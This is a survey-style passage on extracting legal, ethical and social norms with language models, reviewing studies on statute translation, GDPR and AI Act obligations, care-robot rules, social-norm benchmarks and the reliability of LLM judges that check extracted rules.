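### Exceptions and links between rules

Exceptions were a weak point in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, the study of 13 US breach-notification laws. GPT-4o's Python code had to fit a fixed structure with separate places for rules, definitions, exemptions, references and the relationships between them. One researcher had translated all 332 paragraphs by hand in two weeks, providing both worked examples and reference answers. For each of the 182 test paragraphs, the system chose three similar examples from the other 150 to show the model.

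Maryland's law shows why the code must record how provisions relate to each other. One paragraph lets a company delay telling people about a breach if a law enforcement agency decides that the news would impede a criminal investigation. The next requires the company to tell them as soon as reasonably practicable after the agency decides that it no longer would. The code must record the first paragraph as an exception to the duty to notify and the second as a duty that follows the delay. Without the second link, the permission to delay appears to have no end, and the code could wrongly clear a company that never tells anyone.

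Each translation went through 22 tests. One checked that the code ran, five checked its structure, and 16 compared its contents with the reference answers. The system passed 89.4 percent of the tests, with a precision of 82.2 percent and a recall of 88.7 percent. These figures come from the best of three attempts at each paragraph, chosen by the number of tests passed, which would not be possible for a new law without reference answers. Only 40 percent of paragraphs passed every test on the first attempt, and 62.1 percent did so in at least one of three attempts.

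The overall pass rate also hides the weakest parts:

| Part of the translation | Tests passed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a defined term | 95.2% | 100% | 92.8% |
| Type of rule | 89.0% | 86.1% | 94.4% |
| Conditions | 78.7% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Exemptions | 85.9% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Relationships between rules | 85.0% | 33.1% | 45.8% |

Most paragraphs contain no exemption, and the system passed on those by correctly leaving the field empty. When a paragraph did contain one, the system usually got it wrong. The tests required nearly the same wording as the reference answer, so some failures may be harmless differences in where a phrase begins or ends.

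The researchers argue that code suits this task better than ordinary structured text. When GPT-4o filled in a list of fields instead of writing code, it got 31.2 percent of paragraphs fully correct within three attempts. But with code, it got only 38 percent correct when the system did not select similar examples, so choosing good examples seems to have mattered more than writing in Python.

### Naming the parts of an obligation

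Dal Pont and colleagues applied their table of fields to three EU laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the AI Act. A program first collected sentences containing words such as "shall" and "must". Llama 3.3 then classified each one by whether it imposed a duty. A sentence with "shall" doesn't always do so. It can also define a term or set up an institution, as when the AI Act specifies who sits on a board. Of 729 candidate sentences in the AI Act, the model classified 603 as obligations and 31 as prohibitions.

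The model then filled in the fields for each duty. The results went into a knowledge graph, a network whose points are people and organizations and whose links are the duties between them. A search for "provider" returns the duties of every kind of provider, including those the law calls "prospective providers".

Four legal experts judged 30 random sentences from each law, with two experts per sentence. The model classified 84 percent of the sentences correctly. It named the right addressee in 90 percent of cases and the right pre-conditions in 70 percent. Accuracy on pre-conditions ranged from 89 percent on the AI Act to 45 percent on the GDPR.

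The GDPR score is low mostly because the two experts disagreed about what counts as a pre-condition, and the researchers counted every disagreement as an error by the model. The experts agreed on only 48 percent of the GDPR's pre-conditions. In nearly all of those cases they judged the model right, and they both called it wrong in only about 3 percent.

Galli, Dal Pont and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching the AI Act... with AI*, repeated the test on 60 sentences from the AI Act and had a fifth expert settle disagreements. Accuracy was 93 percent for classifying sentences and 97 percent for pre-conditions. They also measured agreement between the experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha for addressees was −0.01, and they interpret negative values as systematic disagreement. This is probably a misreading, because experts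 who mark almost every answer correct would agree almost every time by chance, so a few stray disagreements are enough to push alpha to zero. For example, if two experts rate 60 answers and differ on one, with everything else marked correct, alpha is exactly zero.

Neither study measured how many duties the keyword search missed. Galli and colleagues did compare some provisions with the French and German versions of the act and found no substantial omissions.

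A narrower task is to label the words in a sentence by role. Bakker, Schoevers and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic role extraction in law texts*, labelled the actor, action, object and recipient in 2,335 English sentences from legal texts, following the FLINT scheme. In the data-loss rule, the actor is "a company", the action is "tell" and the recipient is "them". Small language models trained on the labelled sentences reached about 88 percent accuracy, and those already trained on legal texts did better than general ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which received instructions but no such training, reached 60 percent at most. Both are now several generations old, so the gap doesn't show how current models would perform. The four roles also leave out conditions and exceptions, which would have to be extracted separately.

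### Errors in rebuilding a law

The PROLEG study gave a customized version of ChatGPT-5 one fixed set of instructions for Article 6 of the GDPR, which lists the grounds on which an organization may lawfully use personal data, such as consent or a contract. The model had to find related articles and recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law), combine them into a detailed rule, restate it in if-then form and turn it into a program. Lawyers then compared the rules with the regulation and catalogued the types of error, but did not count how often each occurred.

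The model often confused general rules with sub-rules, which explain a term or add detail. For consent, it put the requirement that an organization can prove consent in the main rule and the right to withdraw consent in a sub-rule. It left out the requirement to ask for consent in clear language. It also made the GDPR's general principles a condition of the contract ground, although they apply to every ground. A program using these rules could wrongly conclude that the principles don't apply when an organization relies on consent.

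Some of the model's rules were broader than the law. Under the GDPR, making a service conditional on consent to data processing that the service doesn't need is one reason to doubt that the person consented freely. The model turned this into a rule that such consent is never freely given.

In other places the model drew its own inferences. For example, it inferred that using data is unlawful when it is not necessary for performing or entering into a contract. That is true, but the contract ground covers steps taken before a contract only if the person asked for them. A program that relied on the model's inference would not flag a company that began those steps on its own initiative. Elsewhere the model added a condition about an "EU legal mandate" that the source does not contain.

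One of the reported errors is debatable. The lawyers objected that the model had limited "vital interests" to life and physical integrity, when property might also count. But the model had instructions to use the GDPR's recitals, and Recital 46 refers to an interest "essential for the life" of a person.

The data-loss rule can illustrate two of these errors. An overgeneralized version would be "An organization that loses personal data must tell the people affected within 30 days, unless the data were encrypted." This version would raise false alarms about charities and about companies that lose data about their own staff. An unwarranted inference would be "A company that loses encrypted data does not have to report the loss." The original rule only excuses the company from telling its customers. If another provision requires a report to the regulator, the inferred rule would wrongly clear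 a company that failed to make one.

### Copying an answer and reconstructing a norm

Models are much more reliable when the answer is already in the text. In *ChJGBench*, a test based on Chinese court judgments, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3-Plus copy particular details word for word from passages. It averaged 99.41 percent accuracy over three runs on 5,000 instances.

In the same benchmark, nine other models had to write a court's reasoning and ruling from the facts of a case. Hu and colleagues compared the provisions that the models cited with those in the real judgment. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had an F1 of 0.746 in criminal cases, 0.595 in civil cases and 0.578 in administrative cases. The difficulty of reconstruction explains only part of the gap, because the models also had to recall the law without seeing its text, and a judge's list of provisions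 is not the only acceptable one.

Norm extraction falls between these tasks, because the model is given the law but the law does not contain every answer. A model can copy a 30-day deadline from the text, but deciding when the 30 days start requires interpretation, and even a model that copies very well may not disclose that it has interpreted the text. For example, Article 61 of the AI Act requires that the consent of people who take part in tests be dated and documented, but the sentence does not specify who must do this. When Galli and colleagues had Llama 3.3 fill in this entry and label its source, the model answered "The provider or its legal representative" and labelled the source as background knowledge. Reviewers can use such labels to decide which entries to check first, although the labels can be wrong.

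### Why the scores are not comparable

Ranking these methods by their scores would be a mistake because they deal with different laws, use different models and are scored differently. Bakker and colleagues score labels in a sentence, while Horner and colleagues score whole rules. The breach-law tests require nearly identical wording, but the experts on EU law could accept any answer they considered right.

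Suppose that a model reduces the data-loss rule to "A company that loses customers' personal data must tell them within 30 days." This extraction lacks the exception, yet it could get anything from zero to full marks:

| Way of scoring | Result |
|---|---|
| Four semantic roles (Bakker and colleagues) | Full marks, because exceptions are not scored |
| Table of fields (Dal Pont and colleagues) | Pre-conditions wrong, every other field right |
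| Python tests (*Legal Requirements Translation from Law*) | Most of the 22 tests passed, but the paragraph is not fully correct |
| Comparison with r1 and r2 as reference rules (Horner and colleagues) | Precision 100%, recall 50% |
| Six questions (Horner and colleagues) | 0.5, or 0 in the strict version |

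## Extracting ethical and social norms

The methods described so far all start from an official text. Two lawyers who disagree about the data-loss rule are reading the same sentence, and a court can eventually settle the question. Ethical and social norms often have no official text and no court to settle disagreements about them. Suppose the hotel chain's lost laptop had been encrypted. The law would not require the chain to tell its guests, but many of them might still expect to be told, and guests from different countries might expect different things. Someone has to find out who holds that expectation and whether it amounts to a norm before checking the chain's conduct against it.

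### Written codes and unwritten expectations

Some ethical norms are written down, for example in professional codes, employers' policies and the principles that AI companies draw up for their models. A system can extract norms from these much as it would from a statute, and the organization that wrote the text can clarify or amend it. The main difficulty is that such documents tend to be more abstract than legislation, so open texture, which affects some words in a statute, can affect most of an ethical code. For instance, UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI includes the principle of "human oversight and determination", but a robot's designer can't tell from that principle when the robot should wait for a person.

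Other norms have to be inferred from what people do, what they punish or what they say they approve of. Behaviour alone is weak evidence. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) uses an example from research on animals. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water source, that doesn't make drinking there a norm. The paper proposes three tests for a suspected norm. The members of the group must have come to behave alike. The pattern must depend, or have once depended, on members rewarding and punishing one another. Similar groups must also be able to settle on different patterns. In Indian sharecropping, for example, almost everyone within a village divided the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

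These tests make it harder to mistake a habit for a duty, but the last one suits conventions better than moral norms. If every society inevitably came to punish murder, the ban on murder would fail the test, yet few people would conclude that it is not a norm.

### From a principle to a rule for a care robot

Engineers need rules they can test. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage process for producing them. SLEEC is the field's abbreviation for the five types of norm in the title. The paper's example is a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It assists with cooking and calls emergency support if there is a fire or it finds the user lying on the floor.

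The process begins with a list of the robot's capabilities, because these determine which norms matter. A camera that can detect a fall also raises privacy questions, and a robot that can tell when someone is unwell should have a way to get help. For falls, the list includes detecting a person on the floor, calling emergency support and checking whether the user agrees to the call.

The second stage is elicitation, in which ethicists, lawyers, developers, users and others choose principles and turn them into rules. One principle here is respect for the user's autonomy. A robot can't measure autonomy, so the group needs a proxy, something the robot can check that stands in for the principle. They chose the user's assent, which the robot detects through voice recognition, and wrote a rule, R3. In plain English it reads:

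```
R3
  IF the robot detects a person on the floor
  THEN it must call for help within 4 minutes
  UNLESS the user does not assent:
         it must not call during those 4 minutes
```

Much of the human judgment happens here. Another group might have chosen a different proxy, such as instructions the user gave in advance, or decided that safety outweighs a refusal.

In the validation stage, programs search the rules for conflicts, redundancies and gaps, and here they found two problems. Another rule, R2, requires the robot to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounds just after a user has fallen and refused help, R3 forbids the call that R2 requires. The suggested repair is to shorten the ban to one minute. (The paper's text gives the original length as three minutes, but the rule itself has four.) The second problem is that an unconscious person cannot assent, so R3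 forbids the robot to call for help when the user may need it most. Fixing this requires a new capability, checking whether the user responds:

```
R3'
  IF the robot detects a person on the floor
  THEN it must call for help within 4 minutes
  UNLESS the user responds but does not assent:
         it must not call during the first minute
```

A program can prove that two rules clash, but people have to choose the repair, because even a change in timing can affect how much a person's refusal counts. Under R3', a conscious person's refusal binds the robot for one minute instead of four, even when there is no fire. Making the smoke alarm an exception to the ban would also have removed the clash, while keeping the ban at four minutes.

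In the fourth stage, implementation, developers use the rule to label training data and to build a guardrail, which is software that monitors the robot and blocks forbidden actions. Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail for R3' that blocks the call unless the user assents or a more urgent event, such as a smoke alarm, takes priority. Taken literally, that description omits the new condition, so the guardrail would again leave an unconscious user without help. The omission is probably just loose wording, but a programmer could easily make the same mistake.

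Verification is meant to catch such slips. A program checks a model of the robot's design for any sequence of events that would break a rule. In one candidate design, the robot gave its current task priority over emergencies. The program found a case in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot took five minutes to call even though the user had agreed. The engineers would have to change that design. If no design passes, Calinescu and colleagues consider cancelling the project a good outcome. Even a successful verification shows only that the modelled design follows the rules, not that the microphone will recognize a faint "yes" or that one minute is the right length for the ban.

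Language models have had a supporting role in this work, assisting the people who choose the rules. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) uses them to suggest how a robot's capabilities are related, because people often leave such relations unstated. For example, a model might suggest that calling emergency support also discloses the user's condition, which would make privacy rules relevant. Stakeholders then filter the suggestions. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a model to explain conflicts between rules in plain language, so that people without technical training can help resolve them.

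### Recognizing familiar norms

Language models can predict everyday social norms well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate behaviours are in different situations, such as laughing at a job interview. They asked models to predict the average rating for each of 555 combinations of behaviour and situation. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average than any participant's ratings, and three other models beat at least 96 percent of participants. The comparison favours the models, because the participants gave their own opinions rather than trying to predict the average.

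The models also tended to err in the same direction. On a scale from 0 to 9, people rated reading in church 6.4 on average. GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7, and the predictions from Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of reading hymns and prayers, while the models treated reading as a distraction from the service.

In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) tested whether models could identify norms and violations in stories. They chose five familiar norms, such as knocking before entering a room and not littering, and planned six versions of a story about each. In some versions a character follows the norm, with or without praise. In others the character breaks it and gets away with it, receives gentle advice or is scolded. In the last version, someone also punishes the bystanders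 who failed to object. GPT-4o wrote the 30 stories and turned them into four-panel comic strips. Five models then answered eight questions about each story and each comic, including what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it.

The models averaged 95.33 percent accuracy on text and 83.58 percent on images. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75 and 92.5 percent. Across both formats, median accuracy was 95.8 percent for stories about violations but only 75 percent for stories in which bystanders were punished too. Two of the researchers wrote the reference answers. Outside evaluators checked the answers for only two of the five norms, though they agreed with them almost completely. The test is also easy in one respect, because knocking and littering come up often in any model's training data.

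Conversations are harder, because nobody tells the model that a norm applies. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) distinguish norms that apply between people from norms that apply to the AI system's own manners. A model breaks the first type if it encourages a user to do something rude, and the second if it is rude itself. They started from an existing collection of norms from different countries, such as the Egyptian norm that leaving a little food on the plate shows appreciation for the host.

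For each norm, the researchers created 40 prompts that varied in what the user wanted, how the norm came into play and whether the prompt named the country. Three models answered them in mid-2025. One LLM judge then picked out the norms relevant to each prompt, and another decided whether the answer violated them. The table gives the violation rates.

| Model | Norms between people, country not named | Norms between people, country named | AI's own manners, country not named | AI's own manners, country named |
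|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

All three models violated fewer norms from Western countries such as Sweden and the United States than from China or South Korea. GPT-4o's 11 to 15 percent contrasts with its near-perfect score on the written stories, though the norms in this test were also less familiar.

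These rates are rough. Cheng and colleagues did not check the judges against human experts, and the judges may make the same errors that Strimling and colleagues found across models. It is also debatable whether an answer violates Egyptian etiquette when the user never mentioned Egypt, since without a clue in the prompt the model cannot determine whose norms to follow.

### Learning a group's unstated norms

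*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether language models can work out a group's norms from others' reactions, as a newcomer to a workplace does. The experiments used 48 arbitrary norms that no model could have learned in training, such as replacing "and" with the made-up word "drendal". A small model, Gemma 3 4B, joined two other AI agents to debate difficult exam questions. The other two already followed the norm being tested. If Gemma broke it, they answered only "No response." and withheld their reasoning, which gave Gemma a reason to learn the norm.

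A newcomer with only a record of past debates rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet. They then added modules that studied the debates and edited the newcomer's messages. The most successful module on average edited each message to resemble the others', and followed the norm about 61 percent of the time. It never stated the norm, so a reviewer would have nothing to check. Another module wrote the norm down before applying it, and reached 63 percent with Gemma 4 31B but only 12 percent with GPT-5 nano. Norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, were much easier to follow (61 percent) than those that required using a word an exact number of times (17 percent). The paper's appendix is inconsistent about some of these rates. For example, the rate for including a check mark is 79 percent in the text and 54.5 percent in a table.

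The researchers then gave the other agents harmless personal habits that nobody enforced. Modules that followed the norm better tended to copy more of these habits. In one case the only norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the module inferred that every response must also include a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". In compliance checking, this error would falsely flag anyone who didn't share the habits. The problem persisted when copying the habits had a drawback. When some agents opened with a sonnet and the newcomer had a 200-word limit, both norm-following and exam accuracy fell by more than half for Gemma 4 31B. Young children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback.

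*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a related test. A newcomer moves around a simulated café, shop or similar place for 200 steps, and a red X appears over anyone who breaks a hidden norm. The newcomer must then complete tasks there without breaking the norm. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 percent of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 90.7 percent when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its difficulty lay in working the norm out. People reached 88 percent, but this counts only the best performance on each norm, and only about four people attempted each one.

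The models learned mainly from their own violations and very little from watching others. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, treated keeping a distance from members of other groups as a norm. It observed 173 moves that broke this supposed norm and went unpunished, but revised it only after being penalized itself. A care robot that learned this way would have to offend residents before it learned which behavior to avoid.

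### What would count as a correct answer

The invented norms had known correct answers because the researchers had written them, but people disagree about the correct answers to real ethical questions. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) separates two tasks that researchers often confuse. The first is to predict P(j | q, π), the probability that a member of population π gives judgment j on question q. The second is to derive a judgment from the principles of a moral theory T, with a valid justification. A model can do either without the other. For example, it might predict perfectly that most people care about harm but fail to work out whether a utilitarian, who adds up the harm to everyone, would permit a particular act.

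The case for using a community's judgments as the standard is strongest if there are no moral facts independent of people. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that, without such facts, social acceptability is the closest thing to ethical behaviour that anyone can measure. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) adds that people live by the detailed morality of their own culture. It contrasts this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should pursue the wishes people would share if they knew more and thought faster. The usual objection to relying on a community's judgments is that surveys measure sociological facts, which researchers then present as ethical ones. Members of a community also disagree with each other, so someone has to decide whose answers count.

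Others would use experts, because they think moral judgment is a skill and a good verdict needs good reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, therefore score the reasoning, including whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case and recognizes when it needs more information.

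But experts' answers can be an unreliable standard too. For a 2025 benchmark called MoReBench, philosophers wrote scoring guides for moral dilemmas, and leading models did surprisingly badly. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write such guides themselves. The guides from three leading models captured 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the philosophers' content, compared with 68 to 72 percent for the same models' ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the philosophers' guides broke the benchmark's own requirement to be general, and that rewriting those guides raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average. These results are good evidence that the original scores were too low, but weaker evidence that models reason well. The small Llama 3.1 8B captured 86.2 percent of the philosophers' content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the test may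 mostly reward long lists of considerations. Experts also hold rival moral theories, and Kierans and colleagues point out that no shared dataset records what each theory requires.

Moral realists hold that some moral answers are true whatever communities or experts believe. Their best argument is that whole societies have been wrong, for example about slavery, and that calling this an error makes little sense if approval is the only standard. But even if realism is correct, it may not provide an answer key, because people may be unable to tell which answers are true. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) points out that a benchmark for ethics assumes both that moral facts exist and that people can know them, which even specialists dispute. According to *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), an AI adviser that searches for moral facts without a reliable way to recognize them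 may mistake bias for truth.

### What people approve of and what is right

Suppose a model's report is accurate, and 80 percent of the hotel chain's guests think the chain should tell them about the encrypted laptop. Concluding from the guests' opinion that the chain ought to tell them requires a further premise, such as that a company should do what most of its customers expect. A more accurate survey would not establish that premise. The guests might not know that encryption makes the data unreadable, or the majority might be indifferent to a harm that falls on a few.

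Delphi's developers wrote in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) that the model, which gave moral verdicts on everyday actions, was built on claims of the form "people think abandoning babies is bad" rather than "abandoning babies is bad". *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that a model that issues moral judgments cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms, whatever its developers intend. The objection is persuasive for a system that only answers "It's wrong", because users see a verdict but no mention of the people whose opinions produced it.

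Compliance checking usually has the narrower aim of determining whether an action conforms to a norm that someone has already adopted. A lawyer can report what a statute requires without showing that the statute is just. Similarly, if the hotel chain has promised to meet its guests' expectations about privacy, the promise is its reason to meet them, and it needs only an accurate report of what they are. A survey can test that report. In a related argument, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning AI systems with standards appropriate to their role instead of with individual preferences.

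Predicting whether the people surveyed would approve of an action works as a compliance check only if their approval is the standard that applies. A nurse's professional code may forbid gifts that most patients consider harmless, and a model that predicts the patients' opinion would wrongly clear a nurse who accepted one. A compliance system should therefore name the norm's source along with its verdict, for example "contrary to section 4 of the nursing code" or "contrary to what most guests surveyed this year expect".

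## Checking an extracted rule against its source text

When an extracted norm names the provision it came from, a checker can compare the two. Simple programs can confirm that quoted words occur in the source, that the output has the right form, and that the rules don't contradict each other. Judging whether an extracted norm means the same as its source is harder and requires a person or another language model.

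### What a program can confirm

Many systems require the model to quote the passage behind each rule. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), a program searches the document for each quotation and discards the rule if it finds no exact or close match. This removes rules based on invented quotations. To catch omissions, the system reruns the extraction on a passage if an earlier step marked it as stating a norm and no rule's quotation covers at least half of it.

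*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a similar check for citations in court judgments. The check ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation. Summaries and other free text are harder to check because they need not repeat the source's words. Checking them would take a second model, which might also hallucinate.

A program can also compare the output with a schema, a template that lists the fields and the values each one accepts. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) restricted the model so that it could only write output that fits the schema. Their system turns sentences such as "doctors may read patient records" into rules for software that controls access to files. The restriction reduced the number of unusable outputs from 32 of 714 to zero, but the share that exactly matched the reference answers rose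 only from 44.1 to 44.5 percent.

To test consistency, the same system looks for a permission and a prohibition that cover the same action under the same condition. A solver can do this for rules written in logic. A contradiction doesn't prove that the extraction is wrong, because the law itself may contain it, but it is a reason for someone to check the rules against the source text.

The following extraction of the data-loss rule passes all of these checks:

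```
Quote:       "must tell them within 30 days, unless the data were encrypted"
Type:        obligation
Addressee:   a company
Action:      tell the customers within 30 days
Conditions:  the company lost customers' personal data
             the data were encrypted
Exceptions:  none
```

The quotation is genuine, every field has an acceptable value, and the rule is internally consistent. But the model has turned the exception into a condition, so the duty now applies only to encrypted data. A system using this rule would clear the hotel chain if the chain said nothing about the unencrypted passport numbers, and would raise a false alarm if the laptop had been encrypted.

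Habib and colleagues report that such checks missed most of the wrong rules in work on an earlier system. Researchers altered 120 correct rules so that each one gave access to more than its sentence allowed, for example to a patient's whole record instead of only the medical identifier. Five tests of structure and consistency caught 11 of them (9.2 percent).

### Asking a model whether the text states the rule

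Habib and colleagues check each rule's meaning by having a program write the rule as a plain English sentence. A language model then compares that sentence with the source to check whether the source states the rule. This method caught 94.6 percent of 650 planted errors, such as a wrong actor, a wrong action or a permission turned into a prohibition. It wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of correct permissions. It also flagged 15 of 58 supposedly correct obligations, but many of those did contain mistakes.

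The results on the system's own errors are less reassuring. The researchers judged 31 of the 714 outputs to be wrong. The model's check and a few simple pattern searches flagged 75 sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31. Ten of those 26 contained phrases such as "is presented with", which one of the searches looks for. The researchers' marking guide also treats such phrases as granting permission to view something, so the search was almost bound to find these errors.

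Four of the 31 errors were rules that had lost a condition, and the check missed three of them. None of the planted errors was of this type, so the 94.6 percent doesn't measure how well the method detects a missing condition. A rule without its condition still closely resembles its source. The researchers also told the judge that a rule need only be one of several that the sentence states, which may have made it more lenient. For someone using this method on the data-loss rule, the main concern is an extraction that leaves out everything from "unless" onward.

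### De Jure: repairing rules with a judge's scores

De Jure, a system from the investment company Vanguard, uses an LLM judge to both check and improve extractions. *De Jure* (Guliani, Gill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that explicit criteria can replace human annotation in complex areas of regulation.

The system gives a model one section of a regulation at a time. The model fills in a schema with the section's details (such as its citation and dates), definitions and rules. Each rule has separate fields for its action, conditions, constraints, exceptions, penalties and exact source text. A different model, Cohere's Compass, scores the result on 19 criteria: 6 for the section's details, 5 for the definitions and 8 for the rules. The criteria for rules include whether they are complete, faithful to the source and free of invented content.

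If the average for any part is below 90 percent, the extracting model receives the scores and the judge's explanations and tries again, up to three times. The system keeps the version with the highest score. It finishes the definitions before it scores the rules, so that mistakes in the definitions don't carry over into the rules.

On the US Investment Advisers Act, four extracting models ended with overall averages between 4.74 and 4.85 out of 5. The rules scored lowest of the three parts, at 4.53 to 4.75. Two of the models also worked on HIPAA, the US health data privacy law, and on the EU AI Act. Both averaged 4.76 on HIPAA and 4.71 on the AI Act.

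Guliani and colleagues then compared De Jure's HIPAA rules with those from an earlier system. One model wrote 100 questions about HIPAA, another answered each question once from each set of rules, and an LLM judge compared the answers on six criteria. On average, the judge preferred the answers based on De Jure's rules 73.8 percent of the time when the answering model was given one rule, and 84.0 percent when it was given ten.

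These results don't support the claim about human annotation. The judge's scores are used both to guide the repair and to measure its success, so a system that retries until the score is high and keeps the best-scoring version will get high scores whether or not its rules are faithful. Using different models for extraction and judging prevents a model from grading its own work, but it doesn't fix this problem. The preference test has a similar weakness, because a language model wrote the questions, another picked the winners, and the paper doesn't report that lawyers checked which answers were right.

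Guliani and colleagues reply that a lenient judge would give every text similar scores, but the scores fell from the rigidly organized Advisers Act to the looser AI Act, as they had expected. The drop shows that the scores depend on something in the texts, but not that the judge would detect a reversed exception. On the Advisers Act, all four models, including the small Llama 3.1 8B, received a perfect 5.00 for avoiding invented content. The researchers infer that the schema eliminated fabrication, but a judge that could not detect fabrication would have given the same score. Planting known errors would show which explanation is correct.

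The paper's worked example casts doubt on the judge. Under one paragraph of the HIPAA regulations, organizations "may use any security measures" that reasonably implement the required standards. De Jure labelled this rule "Covered entities must implement security measures" and classified it as a clarification. The judge failed the extraction, and the extracting model tried again.

| Criterion | First version | Repaired version |
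|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 2 | 5 |
| Conciseness | 3 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 2 | 5 |
| Consistency | 4 | 4 |
| Fidelity to the source | 2 | 4 |
| Neutrality | 4 | 5 |
| Actionability | 2 | 4 |
| No invented content | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 55% | 90% |

The repair only lengthened the label and changed the type of rule to "definition-application". The fields that state what organizations have to do stayed the same. Yet the judge's explanation for the low actionability score was that the statement failed to convey what organizations must do, and its explanation for the higher score was that the same statement now gave useful guidance. The new label still has "must" where the source has "may". Other paragraphs require organizations to protect health data, but this one lets them choose how, and neither version of the rule classifies it as a permission.

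Research outside law gives further reason for caution. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) tested a similar loop on 748 tables, where accuracy could be measured independently. Over eight rounds the model produced better versions, but the judge failed to pick them out. Almost no combination of judge, scoring format and tie-breaking rule reliably beat choosing at random. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports an attempt to bring a code-quality judge's scores closer to experts' ratings of 54 software projects. Four rounds of refining the written criteria didn't improve agreement, which rose only when the judge had to give its reasons before its score. Judging regulations may be easier or harder than either task, but these results show that explicit criteria don't guarantee a reliable judge.

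Comparing a judge with people need not take long. *SAGE* (Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts rules from companies' internal guidelines. Experts labeled 300 rules without seeing the judge's decisions, and against those labels the judge had 94.1 percent precision and 97.4 percent recall. De Jure lacks this kind of evidence. However, the judge in SAGE scores clarity, completeness and whether a rule suits its audience, category and severity. None of these criteria directly measures whether the rule matches its source, so the agreement with experts doesn't show that the judge can recognize an unfaithful rule.

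### How an average can hide a failing legal score

Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, combined automated scoring with human review. For a given GDPR article, a drafting agent writes a short story that ends in a yes-or-no legal question. It also formalizes the article as a rule with conditions and exceptions, and lists the story's relevant facts. A program then applies the rule to the facts to get an answer.

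Four verifier agents each give the result a score from 0 to 100. The first assesses whether the story is realistic and relevant, the second whether the formalization has the right form, the third whether the answer follows from the rule and facts, and the fourth whether the rule and facts reflect the law. The drafting agent revises its work until the average score passes 70.

Only the legal verifier checks the rule against the law, and averaging can hide a low score from it. If the other three verifiers each give 90 and the legal verifier gives 20, the average is 72.5 and the sample passes. If the other three scores are perfect, the sample passes even with a legal score of zero, because the average is 75.

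De Jure's threshold has the same problem despite being much higher. A rule with 1 out of 5 for fidelity and full marks on the other seven criteria averages exactly 90 percent, which is enough to pass. Guliani and colleagues tried repairing a part whenever any single criterion fell below 4 and found no benefit. But they measured this by the judge's average scores, which can stay high despite one bad score.

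SAGE avoids this by using the lowest score. It approves a rule automatically only if the judge gives at least 4 out of 5 on every criterion, and it sends the rule to a person if any score is 2 or 3. This sent 28.6 percent of rules to human review. For legal rules, a minimum score for fidelity seems well worth the extra reading, provided the judge can recognize an unfaithful rule.

### What human reviewers found in the GDPR study

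In the GDPR study, 400 samples passed the threshold. Six reviewers chose 120 that looked unambiguous and sorted them into good and bad cases, and a legal expert then reviewed their decisions. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many cases were bad. Each reviewer also read different samples, so their agreement can't be measured. The study can therefore help identify types of error that survive automated checks, but not estimate how common they are.

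The formalizations worked best when the law set out explicit conditions. In one successful example, a fitness app refuses to give a customer, Sofia, her data in a reusable format. The GDPR gives people a right to receive data in such a format if three conditions hold: they ask for their own data, the company processes it automatically, and the processing is based on consent or a contract. The rule listed these conditions and correctly implied that Sofia has the right. The company's refusal didn't change this, because a company can't remove the right by breaching its duty.

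In another sample about the same right, the model made a procedural step a condition of the right itself. The company has to verify who is asking before it hands over any data. If it hadn't yet verified the identity of the customer, Nina, the program returned that she had no right to her data. In law she already has the right, and the check affects only when the company can safely act on it. A compliance system using this rule could clear a company that never checked her identity.

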